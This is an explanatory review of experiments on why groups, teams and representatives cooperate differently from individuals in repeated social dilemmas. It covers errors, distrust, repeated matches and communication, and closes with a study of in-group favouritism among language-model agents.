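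Half the students played as individuals. The others learned they would represent a team from their university against a team from another, and that their whole team would share the result. The students thought their partner was a person, but it was always a computer program. It gave six coins in the first round and then played tit-for-tat, copying the student's previous gift.

For half the students in each role, the computer removed three coins from one side's gift in every fourth round, alternating between the student's gift, starting in round 4, and the partner's, starting in round 8. The students knew that errors could happen, but the computer told them only when it had changed their own gift, never their partner's. The table shows the average number of coins that students meant to give. For games without errors, the last two rows cover the same rounds as in games with errors.

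| | Individuals, no errors | Representatives, no errors | Individuals, errors | Representatives, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 5.83 | 4.68 | 5.57 | 4.93 |
| Rounds 2 to 35 | 6.13 | 6.15 | 5.81 | 4.96 |
| Rounds after the partner's errors | 6.07 | 6.15 | 5.39 | 4.29 |
| Rounds after the student's own errors | 6.33 | 6.33 | 5.82 | 4.98 |

In the first round, before anyone had seen an error or the partner's behaviour, representatives gave about 0.9 coins less than individuals, a difference that just missed conventional significance (p = .052). Representatives soon caught up when there were no errors, probably helped by a partner who reciprocated, but they did not catch up when there were errors. Errors lowered the average gift by 1.19 coins among representatives and by 0.32 among individuals.

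The conclusion that noise harms representatives more depends on the difference between those two drops, which is 0.87 coins. This difference again fell just short of the threshold (p = .058) in a test that adjusted for whether students had played the coin game before, as 134 of them had. The researchers had planned the adjustment in advance, and it is reasonable because experienced players gave more. But without it p = .140, and the published averages imply a margin of error of about 1.2 coins either way. The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence that noise hurts representatives more, and would need replication to be convincing.

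### How one misread gift echoes

A player who copies every move also copies mistakes. Suppose you and your partner both play tit-for-tat and have each been giving six coins a round. In round 8, an error turns your partner's six coins into three. You don't know that it was an error, so you give three in round 9, while your partner copies the six you gave in round 8. In round 10 you give six and your partner gives three. You keep taking turns giving three, and the average gift falls from 6 coins to 4.5.

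The table compares this with two more generous responses. In each cell, your gift comes first.

| Round | You copy exactly | You give one coin more than you last received | You overlook the low gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6, 3 | 6, 3 | 6, 3 |
| 9 | 3, 6 | 4, 6 | 6, 6 |
| 10 | 6, 3 | 7, 4 | 6, 6 |
| 11 | 3, 6 | 5, 7 | 6, 6 |
| 12 | 6, 3 | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |
| 13 | 3, 6 | 6, 8 | 6, 6 |

If you overlook the low gift, cooperation recovers at once. Giving six coins instead of three in round 9 costs you €1.50, but if you retaliated, your partner would give you three fewer coins in round 10, and you would lose €3. Giving one coin more than you received works more slowly, because gifts rise from three coins to four, then five, and only return to six by round 13.

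Repeated errors do more damage. With an error every fourth round, as in the experiment, two players who started at six coins and strictly copied each other would both be down to three by round 8 and to zero by round 16. Over rounds 2 to 35, they would intend to give only 1.6 coins on average. The representatives averaged 4.96, so they must have been quite forgiving, though less so than individuals.

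Forgiveness helps only if the partner will respond to it. Extra coins are wasted on a partner who means to keep everything. People's readiness to forgive should therefore depend on what they think of the partner, and representatives may think worse of a partner than individuals do.

### Why the pattern points to distrust

Greed and distrust should show up after different errors. When an error has reduced a representative's own gift, she can make up for it by giving her partner more in the next round, but a greedy representative will not want to. When an error has reduced the partner's gift, she has nothing to make up for, but she has to decide whether the partner was being stingy, and a distrustful representative will tend to think so.

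After the partner's errors, representatives gave 1.86 fewer coins than in the same rounds of games without errors, and individuals gave 0.68 fewer. This difference between the roles was statistically significant (p = .017). After their own errors, representatives gave 1.35 fewer coins and individuals 0.51 fewer, but the difference between the roles was not significant (p = .122). Reinders Folmer and colleagues conclude that distrust is the more likely reason why representatives cope worse with errors.

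The evidence for this is modest. The extra drop among representatives was 1.18 coins after the partner's errors and 0.84 after their own. These drops are quite similar, and the researchers do not report a test of the difference. Greed and fear may also overlap. A greedy representative could use a disappointing gift as an excuse to keep more, while a fearful one might give less after her own error, expecting retaliation.

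The students' ratings of their partner also give some support to the distrust explanation. Representatives rated the partner as less kind and generous than individuals did, and as more intent on its own earnings. In games without errors, they rated its wish to earn as much as possible at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while individuals rated it at 3.81. But students in both roles had played the same program, which returned their gifts equally faithfully, and they had given almost the same amounts on average. Representatives therefore saw more selfishness in much the same behaviour, as one would expect if people have learned to distrust groups.

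How well students thought of the partner predicted their gifts only when there were errors. This makes sense, because without errors a player can see exactly what the partner chose to give. But these impressions probably explain only part of the result. By a rough estimate from the published statistics, representatives' less favourable overall impression of the partner accounts for about a fifth of the gap of 0.85 coins between representatives and individuals. The belief that the partner cared less about equal earnings, which predicted gifts best, accounts for somewhat over a third. The students also rated their partners after the last round, when those who had given little had received little in return, so low giving may have led to the poor impressions rather than resulted from them.

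Earlier work suggests that the role of representative itself encourages this outlook. *One for all* (Reinders Folmer, Klapwijk and colleagues, 2012) compared representatives with individuals and with ordinary group members. Representatives tended to have more competitive goals in one study and to expect more competition from the other side in another. Belonging to a group cannot fully explain this, because the ordinary members belonged to one too. The studies did not measure choices, but such goals and expectations would lead to low first-round gifts like those in the 2017 study.

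In 2017, the researchers suggested that representatives might be more generous if they could act without fear of punishment by their group. They based this partly on the unaccountable leaders in Pinter and colleagues' experiment, who played without noise. But the researchers' own representatives coped worse than individuals even though they didn't have to face a discussion with their team, which casts some doubt on the suggestion.

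Showing people what the other side intended may be more effective. *It's the thought that counts* reports a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one move in eight went wrong at random. When players could see their opponent's intention as well as the actual move, most responded to the intention alone. If representatives do the same, the neighbours could save the Sunday agreement by showing the daughter the rota.

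### Teams that choose a strategy together

The representatives in Amsterdam had nobody to help them interpret a poor gift, whereas a team can discuss whether the other side meant it. In *Individual versus group choices of repeated game strategies*, Cason and Mui (2019) compared individuals with three-person teams in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where random events could turn a move into its opposite. For most of the experiment, players picked a whole strategy from a long list instead of choosing round by round, and team members could discuss which strategy to pick.

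Errors matter more in this game, because a move can't be partly cooperative. With Cooper and Kagel's payoffs, a single error makes two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and they average 90 points a round instead of 105. Two "grim trigger" players cooperate until the other side competes and then compete for the rest of the match, so one error leaves them with 75 points each in nearly every later round. A forgiving strategy avoids this by returning to cooperation after a punishment.

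Teams chose forgiving strategies and tit-for-tat more often than individuals did. But the most common strategy for both was to compete in every round, and Cason and Mui found that teams and individuals cooperated at similar rates overall. Forgiveness may have added little to teams' cooperation because it achieves nothing against an opponent who always competes.

This result counts against the 2017 researchers' prediction that noise would also widen the gap between groups and individuals when groups decide jointly and opponents are free to choose. Cason and Mui's experiment met both conditions, yet its teams cooperated about as much as individuals. However, their game may have been unusually favourable to cooperation. Cooper and Kagel point out that its payoffs and expected match length were designed to sustain cooperation despite errors. In a comparison without noise, both teams and individuals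 cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which left little room for a difference.

Discussion could make a team either more lenient or more competitive. Cason and Mui found that teams that worried about errors were more likely to choose lenient strategies, which don't punish an isolated betrayal. Teams that used game-theoretic arguments were more likely to choose to compete in every round. Discussion may therefore help a team forgive, but only if someone on the team thinks of errors.

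### When cooperation is the safe choice

In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther studied uncertainty about outcomes. Their 202 participants, mostly students, knew their moves would be carried out but not what losses would follow. In each round, a side could invest 45 points in protection against a possible loss of 100. The investment also reduced the other side's risk.

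| | Other side invests | Other side does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| You invest | Lose 45 | Lose 45, with a 20% chance of losing another 100 |
| You do not invest | 40% chance of losing 100 | 52% chance of losing 100 |

Investing 45 points is like buying slightly overpriced insurance. If the other side invests, investing removes a 40 per cent chance of losing 100 points, which is worth 40 points on average. If the other side does not invest, investing reduces the chance of losing 100 points from 52 to 20 per cent, which is worth 32. A side that cares only about average losses will therefore never invest, although two such sides lose an average of 52 points each instead of the 45 they would each lose if both invested. A second version of the game replaced every gamble with its average loss, making it an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

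Individuals played against individuals, and groups of three against other groups of three, in matches of ten rounds. Group members talked and then decided unanimously or by two votes to one. The figures below show how often each side invested, which was the cooperative choice.

| | Certain losses | Uncertain losses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 78% | 22% |
| Groups | 32% | 52% |

Groups cooperated much less than individuals when losses were certain, as the discontinuity effect predicts, but much more when losses were uncertain. Most of this reversal came from individuals, whose cooperation fell by 56 percentage points under uncertainty, while groups' cooperation rose by 20 points. A theory of the reversal therefore has to explain the drop among individuals as well as the rise among groups.

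Groups cooperated less than individuals when losses were certain and more when losses were uncertain. The known tendency of discussion to exaggerate members' existing leanings cannot explain this, because it would have produced the reverse pattern. Most individuals cooperated when losses were certain, for example, so discussion would have made groups cooperate even more.

The gaps are large, but the statistics probably make them look more certain than they are. The 9,020 decisions came from only 64 individuals and 46 groups. The analysis allowed for lasting differences between players, but not for the influence opponents had on each other's choices over ten rounds.

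Recordings of the groups suggest why uncertainty changed their choices. When losses were certain, 13 of 14 recorded groups agreed every time a member proposed competing for a higher profit. When losses were uncertain, 11 of 30 groups rejected such a proposal at least once, and members gave risk as a reason in 59 per cent of the rejections. A member worked out that competing was better on average in half the groups with certain losses, but in only 17 per cent of those with uncertain losses.

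This fits Tindale and Kameda's explanation of why competitive members are so persuasive. When losses are uncertain, a member who wants to cooperate can also appeal to the group's interest, by replying that cooperation is safer for the group.

Gong and colleagues recognise that this explains only why groups might stop being more competitive than individuals, not why they became more cooperative. They suggest that members hesitate to propose a gamble because the others may blame them if it fails. Members may also want to seem nice in front of one another, which matters more when it is unclear what would be best for the group. The experiment tested neither idea. It also involved only losses, though preliminary results from a follow-up showed a smaller reversal with gains.

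### What could reconcile the results

The type of uncertainty may explain the sharpest contrast, which is that representatives became less cooperative while groups became more cooperative. In Gong and colleagues' game, investing reduced a side's risk whatever the other side did. In the coin game, giving generously after a poor gift was risky, because the partner might really have been selfish. People who are careful with other people's money would invest in the first game and hold back their coins in the second.

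An experiment by Charness and Jackson, which Gong and colleagues describe, supports this reading. In a Stag Hunt, the cautious choice guaranteed 8 points, and the cooperative choice gave 9 or 1, depending on what the opponent did. About a third of the participants chose differently when a silent partner's earnings were also at stake, and 90 per cent of these took less risk on the partner's behalf, which made them less cooperative. The same caution could have made the Amsterdam representatives hold back even if they distrusted their partner no more than individuals did. But it would not explain why they also rated the partner as more selfish.

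Forgiving is also risky, so caution on behalf of others cannot explain why Cason and Mui's teams were more forgiving than individuals. The more obvious difference is that the teams discussed their decisions. Three people are more likely than one to think of an innocent explanation for a bad round, and to see that two sides who keep punishing each other's errors will both lose. Cooper and Kagel's experiment gives some indirect support, since players with silent partners behaved much like individuals, while teams that talked did not. But the experiment had no noise, so it cannot show that discussion helps teams deal with errors.

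The opponents also differed, since Gong and colleagues' groups faced other groups, while the representatives in Amsterdam faced a program whose strategy was neither forgiving nor exploitative. Two representatives playing each other might do worse, because each could misread the other's errors. They might also do better if one broke the cycle with a generous gift, which the program could not initiate.

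Cason and Mui's teams also committed themselves to a strategy from a list, whereas the representatives had to react to each gift as it came. Deciding in advance to forgive a possible error is probably easier than forgiving one that has just cost your team three coins. The bakers could do as the teams did and decide, before anyone has opened on a Sunday, how many open Sundays they will overlook.

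## Repeated play: when teams become more cooperative than individuals

Deciding in advance how many open Sundays to overlook makes sense only if the bakers expect to deal with each other for a long time. They then also have a selfish reason to keep their agreement, because a family that opens this Sunday may face competition every Sunday after. Psychologists have found that groups become much more cooperative when something draws their attention to such consequences. Economists have found that, after several matches against different opponents, teams can even become more cooperative than individuals.

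### Making groups think ahead

*Long-term outcome maximization and the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (Insko, Schopler and colleagues, 1998) tested whether groups cooperate more when competing will obviously hurt them later. Some groups played against other participants, and others played against the experimenters' confederates, who followed tit-for-tat. *War and Peace* (Cohen and Insko, 2008), a review from the same laboratory, reports that groups cooperated 92 per cent of the time against tit-for-tat and 72 per cent against other participants.

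Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, so the groups might just have been returning that cooperation. Another condition in the experiment, in which the confederates played Pavlov, makes this less likely. Pavlov usually opens with cooperation too, but afterwards it cooperates only if both sides made the same choice in the previous round. It is easy to exploit because it alternates between cooperating and competing against a player who always competes. With Cooper and Kagel's payoffs, always competing for 15 rounds earns 1,925 points against Pavlov but only 1,225 against tit-for-tat, while always cooperating earns 1,575 against either.

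Insko and colleagues used their own payoffs, so these totals are only illustrative. But the discontinuity effect was smaller against tit-for-tat than against Pavlov or real opponents, as one would expect if groups notice whether competing benefits them in the long run. Groups that faced tit-for-tat also became more concerned with long-term outcomes, and this concern was associated with cooperation.

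In their other experiment, some groups took turns choosing first, and the group choosing second saw its opponent's choice before making its own. Groups that took turns cooperated 76 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for groups that chose simultaneously. According to Cohen and Insko, a group that saw its opponent cooperate always cooperated in return.

The researchers argue that taking turns made groups think about retaliation. It also meant that a group that already knew its opponent had cooperated had nothing to fear in that round, so some of the increase in cooperation may have come from reduced fear. But reduced fear alone cannot explain why no group exploited an opponent that had already cooperated. A greedy group would have had reason to do so, at least until it remembered that it would soon have to choose first.

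A third experiment isolated the effect of expecting to meet again. In *Interindividual–intergroup discontinuity reduction through the anticipation of future interaction*, Insko and Schopler led some participants to expect a single round and others to expect several, but everyone played only one. Groups that expected a single round cooperated 44 per cent of the time and put the chance that their opponents would cooperate at 47 per cent. For groups that expected several rounds, the figures were 72 and 70 per cent.

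The prospect of more rounds did not help every group. It reduced competition only in groups whose members trusted their opponents and scored high on abstract thinking, which the researchers measured with two personality questionnaires. Among groups that expected more rounds, Cohen and Insko give these rates of cooperation:

- 93 per cent with high trust and high abstract thinking;
- 74 per cent with high trust but low abstract thinking;
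- 10 per cent with high abstract thinking but low trust.

The last figure suggests that foresight does little to promote cooperation without trust. A group that thinks ahead and expects betrayal may well decide to protect itself. However, the researchers could not assign trust at random, and people who already intend to cooperate may assume that others will too.

Individuals did not become less competitive when they expected further rounds. The same was true in *Reducing intergroup conflict through the consideration of future consequences*, which also reports a more direct remedy: asking participants to predict how their choice in one round would affect their opponent's choice in the next. Groups then competed less, while individuals competed little with or without the question. The remedy would be easy to use outside a laboratory. For example, before the bakery family votes on opening this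 Sunday, somebody could ask what it thinks the neighbours will do next Sunday.

Individuals may have competed little for reasons other than thinking ahead, such as fairness, which would leave the reminder with nothing to improve. It therefore doesn't follow that individuals think ahead anyway and groups need a reminder.

Reciprocity also has a drawback, because tit-for-tat prolongs the conflict if neither side starts cooperatively. Cohen and Insko mention that in 2005 the Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon publicly promised to answer peace with peace and fire with fire, and that violence was rising again when they wrote. That one case shows little about whether the strategy works, since neither side was starting afresh.

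### Ten rounds, then a new opponent

Most of the psychologists' participants played a single match. In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, Kagel and McGee (2016) had 52 individuals and 51 two-person teams play a series of ten-round matches, with a new opponent for each match. Individuals played only individuals, and teams played only teams. Cooper and Kagel later used the same payoffs.

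Everyone knew that a match would last ten rounds, which ought to make cooperation harder. No rounds follow round 10, so a player who cares only about points will compete in it. Both sides can foresee this, and cooperating in round 9 won't change it, so they will compete in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Standard game theory therefore predicts that two selfish players who reason perfectly, and know this about each other, will compete in all ten rounds.

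In practice, individuals and teams often cooperated. The table shows how often both sides cooperated in the first round of a match. Its last two columns come from Cooper and Kagel, whose players never knew which round would be the last.

| | Individuals, ten rounds | Teams, ten rounds | Individuals, unknown length | Teams, unknown length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 46.2% | 12.0% | 19.2% | 10.3% |
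| Matches 1 to 3, average | 41.0% | 26.7% | 23.1% | 19.5% |
| Later matches, average | 31.7% | 51.0% | 29.4% | 43.3% |
| Last match compared | 38.5% | 52.0% | 36.5% | 55.2% |

Teams in the ten-round game at first cooperated far less than individuals, as the discontinuity effect predicts. Teams overtook individuals in the third match, and their cooperation rate reached 56 per cent in the sixth. Individuals became somewhat less cooperative over the same period.

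The teams' messages to each other suggest why they changed. Of the 24 teams that competed in the first round, 22 did so mainly for safety. Of the 17 that cooperated, 12 hoped to bring about mutual cooperation and its higher payoff. Kagel and McGee found that the later growth of cooperation rested on two ideas that came up in the chats, that both sides would earn more by cooperating and that the other team would realise this too. The main motive thus shifted from fear to expected profit, with little sign that the teams had become kinder.

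Teams also learned to cooperate even though they gained less from it at first. In the early matches, individuals who cooperated in the first round could expect to finish the match about 92 points ahead of individuals who competed, while for teams the difference was only 22 points. If players had simply moved towards whatever had earned the most points so far, individuals should have learned to cooperate sooner than teams.

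The teams fully expected betrayal towards the end of a match. To see why this didn't gradually destroy cooperation in the earlier rounds, suppose your opponent plans to cooperate through round 9 and compete in round 10, but will compete for the rest of the match if you compete first.

| Round in which you start competing | Your total for the match |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,020 |
| 9 | 1,090 |
| 8 | 1,060 |
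| 7 | 1,030 |
| 6 | 1,000 |

Betraying your opponent one round before they betray you earns you 70 points more than if you both start in the same round. Starting still earlier reduces the gain, and starting as early as round 6 leaves you worse off. Similarly, Kagel and McGee observed that betrayal typically moved only one round earlier from match to match, and that teams tended to stick with the round they had used before. Cooperation could therefore survive for many matches, even though both sides expected it to fail at the end of each.

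### When nobody knows which round is the last

Real opponents seldom know when they will stop dealing with each other. Cooper and Kagel reproduced this uncertainty in an experiment with 104 individuals and 58 two-person teams. Each round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a match lasted ten rounds on average. Teammates chatted by computer and had to agree on a choice, and almost always did.

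One simple plan is to always compete. Another is the grim trigger described earlier, which punishes a single betrayal for the rest of the match. A match lasts ten rounds on average. If both sides play grim trigger, each can expect 1,050 points, and if both always compete, each can expect 750. If one plays grim trigger and the other always competes, the first can expect 680 points and the second 850.

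Let *p* be the probability that the opponent plays grim trigger. Choosing grim trigger over always competing gains a side 200 points if the opponent does the same, and costs it 70 if the opponent always competes. It is the better plan when

200*p* > 70(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.26.

A side therefore needs to believe only that its opponent is slightly more than 25 per cent likely to be cooperative. Even so, 55 per cent of the teams initially planned to compete every time.

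Distrust was the most common reason. Coders found it in the chats of 42 per cent of these teams, compared with 20 per cent for a short-sighted focus on immediate gain. One team reasoned that the others were bound to compete, "so let's get 75 instead of 5." These statements are better evidence than the questionnaires in earlier experiments, because the teams made them before choosing and had no reason to impress a researcher. But individuals left no record of their thinking, so we can't tell from the chats whether teams were more fearful than individuals. Teammates may also have used distrust as a respectable excuse to each other for competing.

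The chats don't fully fit the psychologists' account of long-term thinking. Teams that mentioned the mutual benefits of cooperation were more likely to cooperate in the first round. But teams that discussed how their choice would affect later rounds were no more likely to cooperate than other teams. Some of the teams that looked ahead saw the danger of starting a long conflict and still preferred the safe 75 points. This resembles the result for abstract thinkers who distrusted their opponents, and suggests that looking ahead makes a group cooperative only if the group also believes the other side can be persuaded to cooperate.

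Many teams eventually tried to do that. In 53 per cent of the cases in which a team switched to cooperation by itself, the team's chat showed that it was trying to lead by example. In another 24 per cent, the team wanted to find out whether its opponent was willing to cooperate. A team risks little by leading in a long match. If it cooperates against a competing opponent, it earns 5 points instead of 75, but if the opponent follows, each later round brings 105 instead of 75, so the team recovers the lost 70 points within three rounds.

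Tindale and Kameda's explanation of persuasion in groups could connect early competition with later cooperation. In their account, a member who can appeal to the group's interest has an advantage. At the start, that is the member who wants to compete, since 75 points are safer than a gamble on 105 or 5. After a few matches of earning 75, a member who proposes cooperation can appeal to the same interest. Shared self-interest may therefore push a team in either direction, depending on which choice its members think will earn more points.

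Teams' faster learning, and all of their later advantage, could come simply from having two people who might suggest cooperating. Cooper and Kagel compared teams with a benchmark called "truth wins", which assumes that a team adopts a good idea whenever at least one member would have had it alone. If 60 per cent of individuals would open cooperatively, 84 per cent of pairs would include at least one who would. The actual teams started below the benchmark, presumably because cautious members prevailed, and with experience they only just reached the lower end of its range.

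### How secure the reversal is

In Cooper and Kagel's first match, both sides cooperated in 3 of 29 pairs of teams and 10 of 52 pairs of individuals, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few pairs. The reversal depends on how much teams and individuals changed. The rate of mutual cooperation rose by 45 percentage points among teams and 17 among individuals. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant in a comparison of session averages (p = .075), but it was in regressions that controlled for experience and match length.

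The corresponding test for the ten-round game gave almost the same result (p = .074). Neither experiment is decisive alone, but together they make a good case because the same pattern appeared in two games that give players quite different reasons to cooperate. However, both used students at Ohio State University and the same payoffs, so they are less independent than experiments from different laboratories would be.

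Experience is a better explanation than easier payoffs for why economists found a reversal and psychologists did not. Easier payoffs cannot be the reason, because the conflict of interest was more severe in this game than in Hokkaido. The psychologists' results correspond to the economists' first match, in which teams also cooperated less than individuals.

In Hokkaido, the gap did not narrow over ten rounds, though the groups might have been expected to learn from playing. Cooper and Kagel's results suggest why. The rate of mutual cooperation changed little within a match after the first few rounds, and most of the improvement came from one match to the next. With a new opponent, a team can try a different opening without first having to repair a bad relationship.

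This limits what the reversal implies for the bakers. Two families on one street are playing a single long match, rather than starting a new one with a different neighbour every ten Sundays. They could benefit from the lesson only if they had learned it elsewhere, perhaps from dealing with suppliers.

The match also has to be long enough. A side that exploits a cooperative opponent gains 70 points at once, then loses 30 in every later round. If the chance of another round were below 70 per cent, the expected loss would be smaller than the gain, and selfish sides would have no reason to keep cooperating. Leading by example would also be a bigger sacrifice relative to what it could achieve. Noise could make it even less effective, since an opponent might mistake the gesture for an error.

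### Teams change course less often

Cooper and Kagel also found, unexpectedly, that teams were much more consistent than individuals. The outcome changed from one round to the next 1.43 times per match between individuals and 0.85 times per match between teams. It could change, for instance, because one side stopped cooperating.

The difference is clearest in matches where both sides cooperated in the first round. Among pairs of individuals, 8.9 per cent had stopped cooperating by the second round and 16.0 per cent by the third. Among pairs of teams, the figures were zero and 1.4 per cent. A team member who is tempted to defect or becomes suspicious has to get a teammate to agree, while an individual doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone.

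Teams' consistency does harm when both sides compete in the first round. After such a start, the outcome changed only 0.44 times per match between teams, compared with 1.48 times between individuals. Two families who have both started opening their bakeries on Sundays may therefore stay stuck doing so for longer than two lone bakers would.

The chats partly support this explanation. Teams that discussed only changing course did so 54 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for teams that also discussed staying put. Cooper and Kagel relate this to pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately doubt a practice but assume that everyone else accepts it. A simpler explanation is that one reluctant member could block any change, because both had to agree. Teams that discussed both options may also have had weaker reasons for changing.

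Teams also carried what they had learned from one match to the next. Of the 32 teams that began with a plan to always compete, 20 had a cooperative plan in their last match. Only 3 of the 26 that began with a cooperative plan switched to always competing. But the plans were rarely complete. A typical team decided to cooperate a few times and see what happened, then improvised. Teams that later looked as if they were playing tit-for-tat had often just been reacting to a series of surprises.

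### When one person decides for two

Unlike an individual, a team member makes choices that affect a partner's earnings and has to talk and agree with that partner. The main comparison cannot separate these two differences, so Cooper and Kagel ran four sessions with silent partners, in which one person decided for two and the other could only watch and share the result.

The deciders' first-match figures, given earlier, were much like those of individuals. The table gives how often both sides cooperated in the first round of the last match compared, how much that rate had risen since the first match, and how many times the outcome changed per match. It covers only sessions with the same sequence of match lengths.

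| | Both cooperated, last match | Rise since the first match | Changes per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 44% | 18 points | 1.29 |
| Deciders with a silent partner | 56% | 31 points | 1.89 |
| Teams that talked | 68% | 53 points | 0.87 |

None of the differences between deciders and individuals was statistically significant. Deciders changed course more often than individuals, whereas teams changed course less often. Cooper and Kagel conclude that talking and deciding together explain most of how teams differ from individuals. This is reasonable for the initial distrust and the consistency of play, but less certain for learning, because the deciders' final rate was exactly halfway between those of individuals and teams. Four sessions are too few to rule out that responsibility for a partner helps somewhat.

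The results suggest a trade-off for a group that appoints a representative. A representative who decides alone may avoid a team's initial suspicion, but she also loses the teammate who might suggest cooperating or stop her from abandoning cooperation after one bad result. Advice may not make up for this loss. Cooper and Kagel cite experiments on other tasks in which one-way messages, or an exchange of proposed moves without reasons, did not match the performance of teams that could talk freely.

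These deciders did not become noticeably more competitive, even though their silent partners knew what they had done. Pinter and colleagues likewise told their accountable leaders that the group would know how the leader had influenced its results. But among leaders prone to guilt, Cohen and Insko report, the accountable ones cooperated 63 per cent of the time and the unaccountable ones 98 per cent.

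Perhaps being watched matters little unless the watcher can respond. Cooper and Kagel encouraged silent partners to enter hypothetical choices, partly so that nobody in the room could easily tell who was deciding. A decider could disappoint a partner with little risk of facing them afterwards. It may also be that only people prone to guilt respond strongly to such an audience, and the experiment did not select deciders for that trait. Requiring deciders to explain their choices after each match would help settle the matter, but the experiment did not do this.

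The representatives in Amsterdam are harder to explain. They did not discuss their decisions with a team either, yet they coped worse with noise than individuals did. Playing for one university against another may have made them more aware of a rivalry than someone playing with one anonymous partner would be.

### When opponents can talk to each other

Much of the difficulty in these games comes from having to communicate through moves. One of Cooper and Kagel's teams complained that "if we could just send them like one sentence we'd have it made." *Cooperation through communication* (Kagel, 2018) largely supports this. When opponents could talk without restriction in a game with a known number of rounds, both individuals and two-person teams cooperated in the first round 95 to 100 per cent of the time.

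This is hard to reconcile with the 2003 review, in which Wildschut and colleagues found a larger discontinuity effect when participants could communicate freely. But they measured the gap between groups and individuals, while Kagel's figure is a level of cooperation, and there can be almost no gap when nearly everyone cooperates. Still, in the American experiments, most of which allowed talking, individuals cooperated almost as often as Kagel's players, while groups cooperated only about half the time, so the groups' behaviour is mainly what needs explaining.

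Some of the contrast comes from which rounds the researchers counted. Kagel's figure is for first rounds, while the American figures are mostly averages over whole matches, and players who know when a match will end tend to compete near the end. But this can't explain all of the contrast, because the Hokkaido groups also talked to their opponents and competed more than individuals from the first round onwards.

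Team size is an unlikely explanation. Kagel's teams had two members and most of the psychologists' groups had three, but McCallum and colleagues found the effect with pairs in 1985, and group size made no difference in McGlynn and Harding's experiment.

Players who chat by computer can hide who they are, while the Hokkaido groups met the other side in person. If anything, this anonymity should have made the computer players less cooperative, because the 1995 experiment on identifying votes suggests that anonymous players find it easier to break a promise.

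Repeated matches probably help teams cooperate. Teams that couldn't communicate with their opponents needed two or three matches to become as cooperative as individuals, and a team that has already seen cooperation work should find an offer to cooperate more believable. Groups in psychology experiments have to judge such an offer from their first opponent, without that experience.

The form of the conversation may matter as well. The Hokkaido groups had only seconds to talk to the other side, and only through one member. A promise might be less convincing when one member reports it to two others who didn't hear it. An unrestricted written exchange gives both sides more time to work out a plan and a record of what they agreed to. No single experiment has varied experience and the form of talk separately for groups and individuals, so their relative importance is a matter of judgment. The evidence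 for experience is stronger, because its effect appears within the economists' experiments.

Unlike the groups that voiced distrust and greed in 1995, Kagel's players mostly discussed with their opponents how much more they could earn by cooperating, and said very little about punishing a side that didn't cooperate. If one side competed early in a match, it typically had to compensate the other to restore cooperation.

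With Cooper and Kagel's payoffs, the side that competed could do this by cooperating in the next round while the other side competed. Each would then have earned 180 points over the two rounds, less than the 210 they would have earned by cooperating in both, but neither would be behind the other. The neighbours whose assistant misread the rota could do the same by staying shut the following Sunday while the family opens.

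## Language-model agents that are given a group

A family bakery could leave the Sunday decision to an AI agent, a language model that can take actions as well as write text, instead of sending a daughter to deal with the neighbours. The agent pays no rent and won't have to answer to a brother afterwards. But it has learned from human writing, which is full of rivalries between families, firms and nations, so it might still compete harder for a family than for a lone baker. No experiment that directly compares these two cases has turned up. Most research so far has instead tested whether agents favour other agents with the same group label.

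### What leads a model to favour its group

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran about 4,400 small societies of agents, usually with eight members in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between one member of its own group and one of the other, and a log recorded what it had given and received. Each agent then made several separate decisions, dividing ten points each time. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to a member of its own group minus the points it gave to an outsider.

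The study tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and three of Anthropic's Claude models, including Opus 5.5. The newest were current when the study appeared in October 2026, but Chen did not include the most capable Claude model, and both companies had released stronger models by mid-November.

In one version of the task, the agent could only split the points between the two candidates. The group names alone then produced strong favouritism, 6.2 points on GPT-4.1 mini. In the other version, the agent could also keep points for itself, and the effect of the names on the same model fell to 1.8 points. Across the twelve models on which the names had a clear effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. According to Chen, every earlier minimal-group study of language models had used the first version, including Lee's *Toward a social psychology of AI*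 (2026). An agent with none of its own points at stake may treat a group name as a hint about the role it should play.

When the models could keep points, the log of past rounds affected favouritism more than the names did. The log raised favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the effect extended to strangers with a familiar label. To find out why, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. The table shows the resulting favouritism for five of the models.

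| What the log showed | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favours itself | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Everyone splits evenly | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's own group favours the other group | −5.0 | −9.0 | −6.7 | −5.9 | −3.2 |
| Each group favours itself, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous | 4.3 | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.8 | −4.0 |

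Most models copied their group's behaviour in the log, even when that meant favouring outsiders. In the last row, a candidate's own record conflicted with the general pattern. The four smallest OpenAI models still favoured the stingy insider, while the stronger ones rewarded the generous outsider. Chen concludes that the favouritism is conformity to observed behaviour rather than attachment to a group, and that an individual's reputation can override it.

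Agents' later choices can depend heavily on their first ones. When the agents produced their own history, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so each agent saw an even-handed society and kept splitting evenly. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model is fair, since an even split can also be just an obvious number to settle on, as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

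The size of these effects depends on the task's wording. On GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of history. Chen therefore makes the strong claim only for the nine models on which the effect persisted under every rewording.

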